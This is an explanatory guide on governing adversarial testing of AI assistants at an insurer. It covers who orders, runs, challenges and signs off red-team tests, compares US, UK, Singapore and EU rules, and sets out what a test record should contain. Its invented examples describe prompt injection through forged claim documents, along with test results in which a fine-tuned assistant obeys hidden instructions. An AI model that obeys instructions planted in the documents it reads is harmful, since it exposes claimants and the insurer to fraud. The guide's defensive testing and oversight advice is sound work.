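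Specialist underwriters are selling policies to cover the gap, and some of these depend on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which calls for adversarial testing by outsiders. Armilla, which began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a system before insuring it. In one example Armilla gave, its policy might cover a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85%. A business could not prove such a decline without a reliable initial measurement.

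A business must also tell its underwriter the truth about testing. In 2022 the insurance company Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A business could lose its cover in the same way if it wrongly states on an application form that it red-teams its AI systems. Someone should check the answer against the test record before a director signs the form.

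## Who inside the business should own testing and sign off the risk?

The head of the department that uses an AI system should order its adversarial tests, pay for them and be accountable for the weaknesses that remain. People who did not build the system should attack it, and a risk or compliance team with nothing to gain from the launch should question the results. If a company gives all three roles to one person, that person may be a project manager judging their own project, or a security specialist who can find faults but can't make anyone fix them.

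### Four jobs that "owning" can mean

Whoever orders and funds the tests decides how much testing happens. If the insurer pays for tests out of whatever money the project has left, it will test least when the project is late and over budget.

Testers write the forged invoices, send them and record what the assistant does. They need technical skill and knowledge of real claims, and few people have both.

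Someone else has to challenge the tests by reading the plan beforehand and the report afterwards. That person might ask whether the testers attacked the version that will go live, or whether 25 of their attacks were the same attack reworded.

Finally, someone has to accept the remaining risk by recording a decision to deploy the model despite a known or likely weakness. This should be one named person. A committee can advise, but if its members approve a launch together, each can later say they relied on the others' judgment.

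The head of claims can both order the tests and accept the remaining risk, because the claims department gets the benefit and bears the cost. The testers shouldn't accept the risk, because they don't control the repair budget and can't usefully challenge their own tests.

### Which team suits which job

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Knows the system and its users best | Low, because managers judge it on launching | Can delay its own work but has reason not to |
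| Security team | Knows how attackers work, but less about claims | Fair, unless it built the safeguards | Often strong for hacking risks, unclear for harmful answers |
| Risk or compliance | Knows the law and the company's limits, but seldom how to attack a model | Good | Depends on what the board has granted |
| Internal audit | Knows how to check whether staff followed procedures | The best inside the company | Usually none, but it reports to the board |
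| Outside testers | Have seen attacks on many companies, but not this one's files | Good, though they may want to be hired again | None |

None of the candidates is strong in all three columns, so the insurer has to combine them. A security specialist and a claims handler would make a better red team for the payment assistant together than either would alone. The insurer's fraud investigators are also good candidates, because they know what forged invoices look like. ETSI recommends independent testers, and outsiders are most useful where the insurer's own staff lack the skill or would have to criticise their manager's project.

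The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends separate management for development and testing, so that testers can push for a change of course. This separation matters more than which department the testers work in. A tester in the data team whose pay and promotion depend on the head of data will find it hard to delay that person's launch.

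### The three lines model and its weaknesses

Large companies, especially banks, often divide this work using the "three lines model". The people who run an activity own its risks, a risk or compliance function oversees them, and internal audit checks that the arrangement works. *Risk Management*, from Ireland's National Treasury Management Agency, describes a typical version in which business areas have "primary responsibility" for identifying and controlling risks day to day. The BIS, an international organisation owned by central banks, uses the term "control functions" for risk management, compliance and internal audit, and defines their responsibility as independent from management.

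At the insurer, the claims department would own the payment assistant's risk. The risk function would set the largest tolerable loss and challenge the tests. Some months later, internal audit would check that someone had signed the decision and that the promised fixes were complete.

Security teams fit this model badly because they may end up overseeing their own work. Staff who configure the assistant's filters are helping to run it, but they may also write the security policy and approve exceptions to it. The insurer should decide and record which role they have for each assistant.

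The three lines model has a mixed record even in banking. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk and compliance staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, still described problems with the model's design and implementation, along with "tensions and cultural disconnects" between the lines.

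The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the Three Lines of Defence model in 2020 and renamed it the Three Lines Model. According to Doyle, in *The Governance Library*, the revision put more weight on accountability to the governing body, but the model still depends on the board reading the reports.

In adversarial testing, each successive check tends to involve people who know less about the system. A risk manager who has never seen a prompt injection may approve a report of 300 clean trials because the number seems large. An internal auditor may then confirm that the risk manager approved it. One skilled reviewer would protect the insurer better than both signatures, so the insurer should train or hire at least one person in the risk function who can read such a report critically.

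### What US bank supervisors ask about bought models

Banks have long bought statistical models, for example to score borrowers, without being able to see inside them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised banks to manage these models by the same principles as models they build themselves. RiskSpan, which validates models for clients, lists the usual obstacles to checking bought models. Validators often can't interview the developer or read the code. Documents and development data are missing, and the effect of custom settings is unclear. The insurer would face most of these obstacles with the assistant it bought.

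Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to obtain the vendor's test results, compare the model's performance with their own outcomes, and record and justify any customisation. Documents had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked.

The guidance was fairly flexible about independence. Validators were generally supposed to have no stake in the result, but developers and users could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically. This suits the insurer's fine-tuned assistant, because the data team is best placed to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and someone outside the team can check the prompts, the judging and the conclusions.

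The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), a blogger's summary, says that "effective challenge" in the new version depends on competence, independence and the standing to compel change, which are close to the three columns in the table of candidates. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* reports that the quality of a review now matters more than strict separation between departments. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that general principles have replaced detailed duties for boards and auditors.

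The rules on models bought from vendors changed less. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a bank that outsources a model keeps the risk. It should understand the vendor's model as far as possible, monitor it, and include any customisation in its validation.

But the new guidance does not cover the insurer's kind of assistant, even at a bank. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, leaves the controls for anything excluded to each bank's own risk management and governance. The agencies promised to request information about banks' use of such AI, but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

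The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that supervisors can still object if poor risk management leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law.

There is a technical case for treating generative AI separately. A validator can compare a credit model's predictions with the loans that later went bad, but the insurer has no equivalent record of attacks nobody has tried. The advice on who should review whose work applies either way, and a deployer can follow it without waiting for the agencies.

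### How the UK and Singapore differ

The UK's main rules on model risk are in SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). According to the Bank of England's *PS6/23* (2023), the statement applies to banks approved to use internal models to calculate capital, though the PRA already expected firms of every size to manage model risk. UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23* says the statement covers models from outside vendors, even those embedded in a larger product.

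SS1/23 expects a bank to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk and to carry out a self-assessment at least once a year. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* describes a long-standing standard for documenting stress-test models, under which an independent third party should be able to understand and, in principle, replicate the results. A red-team report that met this standard would be far more useful than a one-page summary.

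Addleshaw Goddard explains that UK regulators plan no special AI rules for finance because they consider that existing rules, including SS1/23, already apply. Those rules also include the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers insurers too. Under this regime, regulators can hold a senior manager personally responsible for a breach in their area that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent, so the person who signs off the risk has a good reason to read the test report.

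Banks have told UK regulators that existing model risk methods are difficult to apply to AI. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that risk functions remain cautious about AI, and that current approaches to model risk may not be sustainable as autonomous systems spread. A risk function that has to validate every small AI tool in full will either delay deployment or start approving tools without much thought.

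Singapore's approach is the most useful to the insurer because it covers insurers and generative AI directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents. Firms also remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

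Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* summarises the November 2025 draft's proposals for third-party AI. A firm would test these products for its own use and with its own data, and would run extra tests if the vendor disclosed too little. The insurer would therefore need a larger testing budget if a supplier refused to share its results.

| | US guidance | UK SS1/23 | Singapore guidelines |
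|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that use approved internal models | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Covered by general principles | Included, as are AI agents |
| Bought models | The bank keeps the risk | Included | The institution remains accountable |
| Timing | Issued April 2026 | In force since May 2024 | October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems, October 2028 for controls over an AI system's life cycle |

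### What a deployer can take from the EU's four responsibilities

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of the most powerful models to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a report interpreting this division, which it considers the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. The report compares the Code with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist.

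| Responsibility | Who holds it at a model developer | Nearest equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | The head of claims |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | The chief risk officer |
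| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

The most useful rule for a deployer is that the executive who monitors the risk must not also run the business that creates it. The insurer would break this rule if its chief technology officer both built the payment assistant and chaired the group that reviews its tests.

Under the Code, companies should also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A deployer needs less computing power than a developer, but its testers still need a separate copy of the system, access to its logs and some of the claims handlers' time. A head of claims who has formal responsibility but no budget for these things can't do much to fulfil it.

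Some of the Code's signs of a healthy risk culture also apply here. Staff should know how to report a concern, managers should act on the reports, and nobody should suffer for making one. A claims handler may be the first to notice that summaries from the assistant the insurer bought sometimes leave out signs of fraud, and the insurer will learn of it sooner if the handler knows whom to tell.

Other parts fit a deployer less well. The Code deals with large-scale dangers to society, so a board committee need not discuss every office chatbot. It also assigns risk assessments to the executive who monitors the risk. If the insurer copied this literally, it might leave out the claims handlers, who know the files best. They should help write the attacks even if the risk function reviews the results.

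### Who is accountable today

Surveys suggest that most financial firms have made somebody accountable for AI, but they often share the responsibility widely. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms. Of these, 84% had a person accountable for their AI framework, and 72% said executive leadership was accountable for particular uses of AI. Most named at least three accountable people or bodies. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it only partly, largely because they used models from third parties.

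The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw AI governance and 17% said the board did.

Both surveys are more than two years old and relied on respondents' accounts of their own organisations. They also covered AI governance in general, so they can't show who carries out adversarial tests or whether that person can delay a launch.

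### How much risk one person may accept

The insurer probably already limits how large a claim each manager can approve. It can limit sign-off of AI risks in the same way, so that nobody accepts a possible loss larger than they could otherwise authorise.

Suppose that the payment assistant can pay up to €500 per claim and €20,000 a day in total, and that the insurer expects 2,000 forged invoices a year. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If that bound holds for real invoices, at most about 20 forgeries a year would succeed on average, at a cost of

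2,000 × 0.01 × €500 = €10,000.

But if one wording works every time, a fraudster who found it could use the full daily limit until somebody noticed. If the finance team checks the payments once a week, the loss could reach

7 × €20,000 = €140,000.

A head of claims with authority for losses up to €100,000 could accept the first figure but not the second. The insurer could refer the decision to a more senior executive, or the finance team could check payments every day, which would reduce the worst case to about €20,000. This limit on authority can therefore lead to a better safeguard without any change to the model.

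Sign-off is easier to assign when the risk is financial. If the payment assistant discloses a medical file, however, the claimant bears much of the harm, and the head of claims has no authority to waive the claimant's legal rights. Before sign-off, the compliance team should confirm that the remaining risk is lawful. The company's data protection officer can advise but shouldn't sign, because the GDPR does not allow that officer to hold duties that conflict with the role.

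Companies also have to decide whether the risk function can stop a launch. A veto protects against a head of claims launching too early under deadline pressure. But the risk function gets blamed for failures and gains nothing from successes, so with an absolute veto it may block too many launches. The head of claims may also stop thinking about risk and wait for permission.

A better rule would let the risk function pause a launch and allow only an executive senior to the head of claims to lift the pause, with written reasons. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* similarly asks boards to agree on senior ownership of cyber risks and to connect them with the organisation's wider risk management. After launch, the staff who monitor the payment assistant need the power to switch it off immediately, because fraud could continue while they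 wait for a meeting.

### Duties for the insurer's assistants

The last column covers a claims model that the insurer trains from scratch.

| Job | Bought assistant | Fine-tuned assistant | Payment assistant | Model trained in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and fund the tests | Head of claims | Head of claims | Head of claims | Head of data for the model, head of claims for its use |
| Carry them out | Security team and claims handlers, after reading the supplier's results | Data team compares the model before and after; security team and claims handlers attack the assistant | Security team, fraud investigators and outside testers | Data team runs routine tests; a separately managed team and outside specialists attack it |
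| Challenge them | Risk function | Risk function, with a data specialist who did not work on the model | Risk function, with the finance team checking the payment limits | Risk function, with outside validators if it lacks the skill |
| Accept what remains | Head of claims | Head of claims | Head of claims, or a more senior executive if the possible loss is too large | An executive senior to both heads |

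Internal audit would check a sample of these decisions each year. It should take no part in the tests, or it would later have to audit its own work.

The fine-tuned assistant needs more of the data team's time than its place in the claims department suggests, because only the data team can access the fine-tuning data. The AI risk-management profile advises organisations that fine-tune a model to consider following its guidance for original developers, including on tests and documents that require this access. The head of data has even more influence over the evidence for the model trained in-house, so somebody more senior should accept its risk.

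### A version for a firm of twenty people

A small firm can't staff three separate lines. Suppose an insurance broker with twenty employees buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Order and fund the tests | The manager of customer service |
| Carry them out | Two employees who did not choose the product, using real questions with the names removed |
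| Challenge them | The person responsible for compliance, or an outside IT adviser who did not sell the product |
| Accept what remains | The managing director |

This is less independent than the insurer's arrangement, but Singapore's supervisor has recognised a similar compromise. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, good practice in a 2024 review of banks included either independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on the risk. Even without a risk department, a colleague who is free to tell the managing director that the chatbot isn't ready provides a real check.

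The two employees can check whether the chatbot misstates a policy or reveals another customer's details, but they probably can't test it against a skilled attacker. If the broker can't afford someone who can, it should keep the chatbot away from customer files and payments, which would leave the managing director with a much smaller risk to accept.

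## What should a test record contain?

A test record should let someone who was not there repeat the test and understand why a manager decided to deploy the system. Most published AI test results don't contain enough detail for anyone to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one basic detail, such as the temperature setting or the prompt format. Where both a developer and an outsider reported results, developers gave none of these details and outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

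A deployer's record also has to cover the decision that followed the test, which a benchmark report leaves out.

### The system and its history

A test record should start with the **exact version** of the model and of everything around it, including the instructions, document sources, tools, filters and settings. Without this, the insurer can't tell whether a result still applies after an update. For a downloaded model, staff can record a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. For a hosted model, they can record only the name and version the host gives, the date, and how they accessed the model.

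A test record should state how the tester accessed the model, because the same model can behave differently in different products. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 schemes for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website or another company's product. Most of the schemes ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

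The record should also list the **changes made and who made them**. If nobody logged the changes, the team has to guess whether the training data, the instructions or the document search caused a new fault.

The record should also list the **supplier evidence** the business relied on, with the date, the version tested and the organisation that ran each test. Otherwise a manager may approve a product because of a system card for a different model. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A supplier's score therefore deserves less weight if nobody else has reproduced it.

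### What the testers tried

The entry for **threats considered and left out** needs a reason for each omission. Otherwise, a reader may assume that the assistant resisted an attack that was never tested. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), red teams in conventional cybersecurity agree with their host beforehand on the scope, the attackers to imitate and the reports to deliver. AI red teams have been less consistent about this. The record can include the signed agreement.

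The record should also include the pass threshold and the date it was set. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) advises setting thresholds in advance but lets a business lower one later with a justification, such as another safeguard that will catch the errors. For output that breaks the law or could cause severe harm, the kit suggests a threshold of zero failures on the test set.

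The entry for **method, prompts and number of attempts** should include the instructions the testers received. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic and Meta, into 45 versions. They gave every version to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined harm. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones.

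A test record should include the instructions given to the testers. An insurer can't sensibly compare this year's failure rate with last year's if someone rewrote those instructions in between. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret results without the instructions, which goes slightly too far, because an attack that works is a real fault whatever the testers were told.

The record should list the testers' names, skills and employers, the hours they spent, and whether any of them built the system. The exercises reviewed in the same study ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

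### What the testers found

The record should explain **how the testers judged the answers**, including what counted as a failure, who or what decided, and how often people agreed with any automatic judge. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a fall in the failure rate only reflects a more lenient judge.

**Results** should include counts as well as percentages, with a range of uncertainty. Counts are needed because tools calculate percentages differently. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, the manual for a commercial testing tool, explains that the tool's success rate excludes attacks that ended in a technical error. If 40 of 100 attacks end in errors and six succeed, the tool reports 10%, while one that counts every attempt would report 6%.

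Each successful attack needs its own entry. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automatically records the severity, the attack, the system's answer, the technique used and a link to the full conversation. The platform also tags each finding with OWASP and NIST categories. The tags help a team sort its findings but are not evidence that the business complies with either organisation's guidance.

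The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* from Japan's AI Safety Institute (2024, revised March 2025) recommends that testers also record why they counted an attack as a success and whether the people running the system noticed it. An attack that the insurer's fraud team spotted within minutes is less urgent than one that nobody saw. The guide also warns that automated scans produce many false positives, so a person should confirm each finding before it enters the record.

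**Fixes and retests** depend on the logs. AISI Japan advises testers to save everything their automated tools record and to send manual attacks through a proxy, a relay that can log whatever passes through it. After a fix, the team can then repeat the exact attack that worked, rather than a similar one based on a description. Testers who find a serious and urgent fault should immediately tell the people who can fix it, then write the report.

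### What the business decided

The **residual vulnerabilities** section lists each remaining weakness, the harm it could do and the person responsible for it. The **risk acceptance** records who signed it and why, any limits on use and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception tends to become permanent once the people who remember the reason for it have left.

**Retest triggers** should be specific enough for junior staff to recognise. For example, the record could list "any new type of document" instead of "significant changes", which is too vague.

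The last entry links the record to **monitoring and incidents**. Longpre and colleagues distinguish a flaw, which lets a system break a safety or security policy, from an incident, an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. If staff link every incident to the flaw that caused it, the manager who accepted a risk can see whether it is causing more harm than expected.

The entries differ somewhat between kinds of model.

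| Field | Off-the-shelf model | Fine-tuned model | Model trained in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Supplier's version, plus the settings the business controls | Checksums of the original and the changed model | Checksum of the model |
| Changes made and by whom | Instructions, documents, tools and filters | Also the training data, settings and person responsible | The full history of data and training |
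| Supplier evidence | Needed | Needed, marked as covering only the original | Only for bought data and components |
| Threats considered and left out | Those arising from the business's own use | Also lost refusals and bad or planted training data | Also dangerous capabilities |
| Method and results | Tests of the whole system | The same tests on the original and the changed model | Tests of the model alone and of the whole system |
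| Testers; judging; fixes and retests; residual vulnerabilities; risk acceptance; retest triggers; monitoring and incidents | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### A completed record for the fine-tuned assistant

**Every name, date and figure in this example is invented.**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Claims Draft 1.2, built on a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model; checksums of both files; instructions version 14; temperature 0.2 |
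| Changes made and by whom | The data team fine-tuned the model on 100,000 past claims on 12 October 2026 and retrained it on 20 November |
| Supplier evidence | The developer's model card, which covers only the original model and gives no results for hidden instructions |
| Threats considered | Hidden instructions in claim documents; rejection of valid claims |
| Threats left out | Fraudulent claims planted in the training data, because nobody on the team could test for them; outside testers will do so by February 2027 |
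| Limits set before testing | Hidden instructions: no worse than the original model. Valid claims: wrongly rejected in at most 6% of cases, in any language |
| Method and attempts | 600 forged documents (120 attacks in five wordings each) and 600 valid claims; three answers per case, with one bad answer counting as a failure |
| Testers | Two security specialists and two claims handlers, for ten days; none had worked on the training |
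| Judging | Software compared each draft with the correct decision; two other handlers checked 150 drafts without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed with the software on 146 |
| Fixes and retests | Retraining with 4,000 more claims that had foreign-language documents; full retest on new cases, 23 to 27 November |
| Residual vulnerability | The assistant obeys hidden instructions more often than the original model did |
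| Risk acceptance | Anna Keller, head of claims, 2 December 2026; expires 31 May 2027 |
| Limits on use | Claims of up to €1,500 only; the handler reads the original documents before opening the draft |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model or instructions; a new type of document; a higher claim limit; a newly published attack |
| Monitoring and incidents | The fraud team logs every hidden instruction it finds; more than five in a month reopens the decision |

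The results, also invented, have 95% ranges in brackets.

| Failure | Original model | First fine-tuned version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a hidden instruction (600 documents) | 12, or 2.0% (1.1–3.5%) | 33, or 5.5% (3.9–7.6%) | 30, or 5.0% (3.5–7.0%) |
| Rejected a valid claim, documents in the insurer's own language (400 claims) | 36, or 9.0% (6.6–12.2%) | 12, or 3.0% (1.7–5.2%) | 14, or 3.5% (2.1–5.8%) |
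| Rejected a valid claim, documents in another language (200 claims) | 16, or 8.0% (5.0–12.6%) | 34, or 17.0% (12.4–22.8%) | 8, or 4.0% (2.0–7.7%) |

A single score for valid claims would have hidden the second fault. Across all 600 claims, the first fine-tuned version wrongly rejected 7.7%, slightly fewer than the original's 8.7%. The separate rows show that it wrongly rejected far more claims from people with foreign-language documents than the original did, probably because the training files contained few such documents.

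Retraining brought that rate below the 6% limit, but the true rate could still be as high as 7.7%. The record should include that figure for whoever signs. The ranges for hidden instructions are somewhat too narrow because five wordings of the same attack are not independent.

Retraining did not fix the hidden instructions, so the assistant missed one of the limits set before the test. Keller's reason for accepting this rests on the cap. The insurer expects about 60 such documents a year. Even if every one of them succeeded and the handlers caught none, the loss would be at most

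60 × €1,500 = €90,000,

which is within the €100,000 that the head of claims may accept. The calculation depends on the estimate of 60, so the fraud team's monthly count is the most important entry to keep up to date. If fraudsters start sending 20 such documents a month, Keller's reason no longer holds and the decision reopens automatically.

### Published templates

No published template covers all of these fields, but a deployer can combine several. The closest is AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), which comes with sample documents from a real test of a system that searched a set of files. The testers describe the attacks and the technical risk in one report, then the managers responsible for the system add the effect on the business and the proposed remedies in a second. The sample final report has sections for the purpose, a summary, the team, the schedule, the attack scenarios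 with their results, a risk analysis and possible improvements. The insurer could use these headings almost unchanged.

Other templates are more specialised. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier papers, is for reports by auditors and evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for developers who test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is a form for reporting flaws in other organisations' AI.

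| Template | What a deployer can take from it | What a deployer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Japan's guide | Separate reports by testers and managers; retests from the logs | An expiry date for each accepted risk |
| IMDA's Starter Kit | Pass marks set in advance; comparison with the original model | Results from after the launch, since the kit mainly covers tests before it |
| *Audit Cards* | Headings for who tested, with what access, and who reviewed the work | The decision to deploy |
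| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | A way to report tests without publishing dangerous details | Everything specific to its own use |
| *Evaluation Cards* | The settings someone needs to repeat a benchmark | Decisions made before and during the test |
| FLARE-AI | The details a developer needs to fix a fault | The rest of the test, including attacks that failed |

The reporting forms in Longpre and colleagues' survey vary in length. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. A long form helps the recipient but makes people less willing to submit a report. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows up to 30, depending on the answers to the first few questions.

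### Do test records change decisions?

A template can change what people write down, but the evidence that documentation improves decisions is thin. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) studied people who documented a model with DocML, a tool that prompts them for the sections of a model card. They recorded more about ethical considerations and the problem the model was meant to solve, which public documentation often omits. All but two also avoided the contradictions between documents that arose in the group without the tool.

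Documentation can also change what readers understand. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) found that people understood a model's behaviour better when they could try the model out inside its documentation. The paper adds that documentation can prompt ethical thinking "but will never substitute for it". Neither study measured whether documentation led a business to delay a launch or fix a fault, which is what a deployer would most like to know.

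Experience with model cards supports the objection that test records will become paperwork. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed the documentation of 32,111 models on Hugging Face and found a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. It also noted that model cards have no equivalent of peer review. Reuel and colleagues add that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work between teams and are not widely used. A busy team can fill in all the fields above with bland phrases and produce something that looks much like a careful record.

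The insurer can reduce this risk by having software fill in the fields that need no judgement, such as the version, settings, logs and counts. People can then spend their time on the threats left out, the residual vulnerabilities and the reason for accepting them. The risk function should read those three fields critically and send back vague answers.

Some fields also require someone to act. If Keller's acceptance expires on 31 May and nobody renews it, the claims department has to stop using the assistant. No study has tested whether expiry dates work this way for AI, but an entry that can end a system's use is harder to ignore than a paragraph about limitations. Once a year, internal audit could check whether any record had led to a fix, a limit on use or a delay. If none had, the insurer should shorten the form or replace the people who review it.

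### How long to keep a record and who may see it

AISI Japan lets each organisation decide how long to keep test records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep them for ten years. Other businesses could reasonably keep the main record for as long as they use the system, and afterwards for as long as someone harmed by it could still sue. The insurer's raw logs may contain claimants' medical details. It can delete the logs sooner if it keeps the attacks for future retests, with invented claimants in place of real ones.

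A record that includes working attacks is useful to criminals, and AISI Japan calls for strict protection against leaks. The simplest protection is to split the record in two. The main part gives the results, decisions and limits on use. The exact attacks go in a locked annex that only the testers, the people making repairs and the reviewers can open.

An outsider may still want proof that the annex supports the main part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. An insurer could do the same with an outside testing firm. If it can't reveal its testers' instructions, it can describe them using the 13 properties that Feffer and colleagues identified, such as how long the instructions were and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

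Different outsiders need different parts of the record:

- **Suppliers** need the working attack, the version, the access channel and the date, since they can't fix a fault they can't reproduce. The insurer should also mention whether anyone has already made the flaw public. Recipients use this to decide what to fix first, but only two of the 12 schemes ask for it.
- **Customers** need to know what the system can't safely do and how to reach a person. They don't need the wording that defeats it.
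- **Regulators** may be entitled to the full record, depending on the law. The insurer should keep a copy ready and mark the confidential parts in advance.

A flaw in a hosted model may affect several companies, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely pass reports on. The insurer should therefore report a flaw to both the product's supplier and the developer of the model inside it. FLARE-AI can send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports and lets the sender choose the recipients. It does not produce the reports that regulators require, and nobody has measured whether it leads to faster repairs.

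Some evidence should never go into a record. If the clothes shop with the virtual fitting room finds that its tool can generate sexual images of children, keeping a copy as proof may be a crime. FLARE-AI begins with a question about such material and directs the sender to the proper authorities, but few existing schemes offer any guidance on this.

### A minimum version for low-risk uses

A tool that suggests headlines for the staff newsletter needs only a one-page record if it can't reach confidential files, take actions or affect decisions about people.

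| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Headline Helper, web version, checked 1 December 2026 |
| Permitted use | Staff newsletter only; no personal data |
| Supplier evidence | System card for the model inside; no tests of the product |
| What we tried | 30 prompts by two editors in one hour; two offensive headlines |
| Who accepts the risk, and until when | Head of communications, until 1 December 2027; an editor approves every headline |
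| What would require a full record | Access to company files, publication outside the company, or a complaint |

IMDA accepts that a business with limited resources may run a suitable subset of a test, but suggests testing more thoroughly if the results are poor. Software can produce part of the test record. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, users of its free tool Moonshot choose a test and the number of prompts, then download a report with a grade from A to E. The business should write the number of prompts beside the grade, because an app that gets an A with no failures in 20 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

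The permitted use is the entry most likely to become outdated. If someone in the claims department starts pasting customers' letters into Headline Helper, the one-page record no longer covers how staff use the tool, and the insurer needs to stop that use or test it properly.
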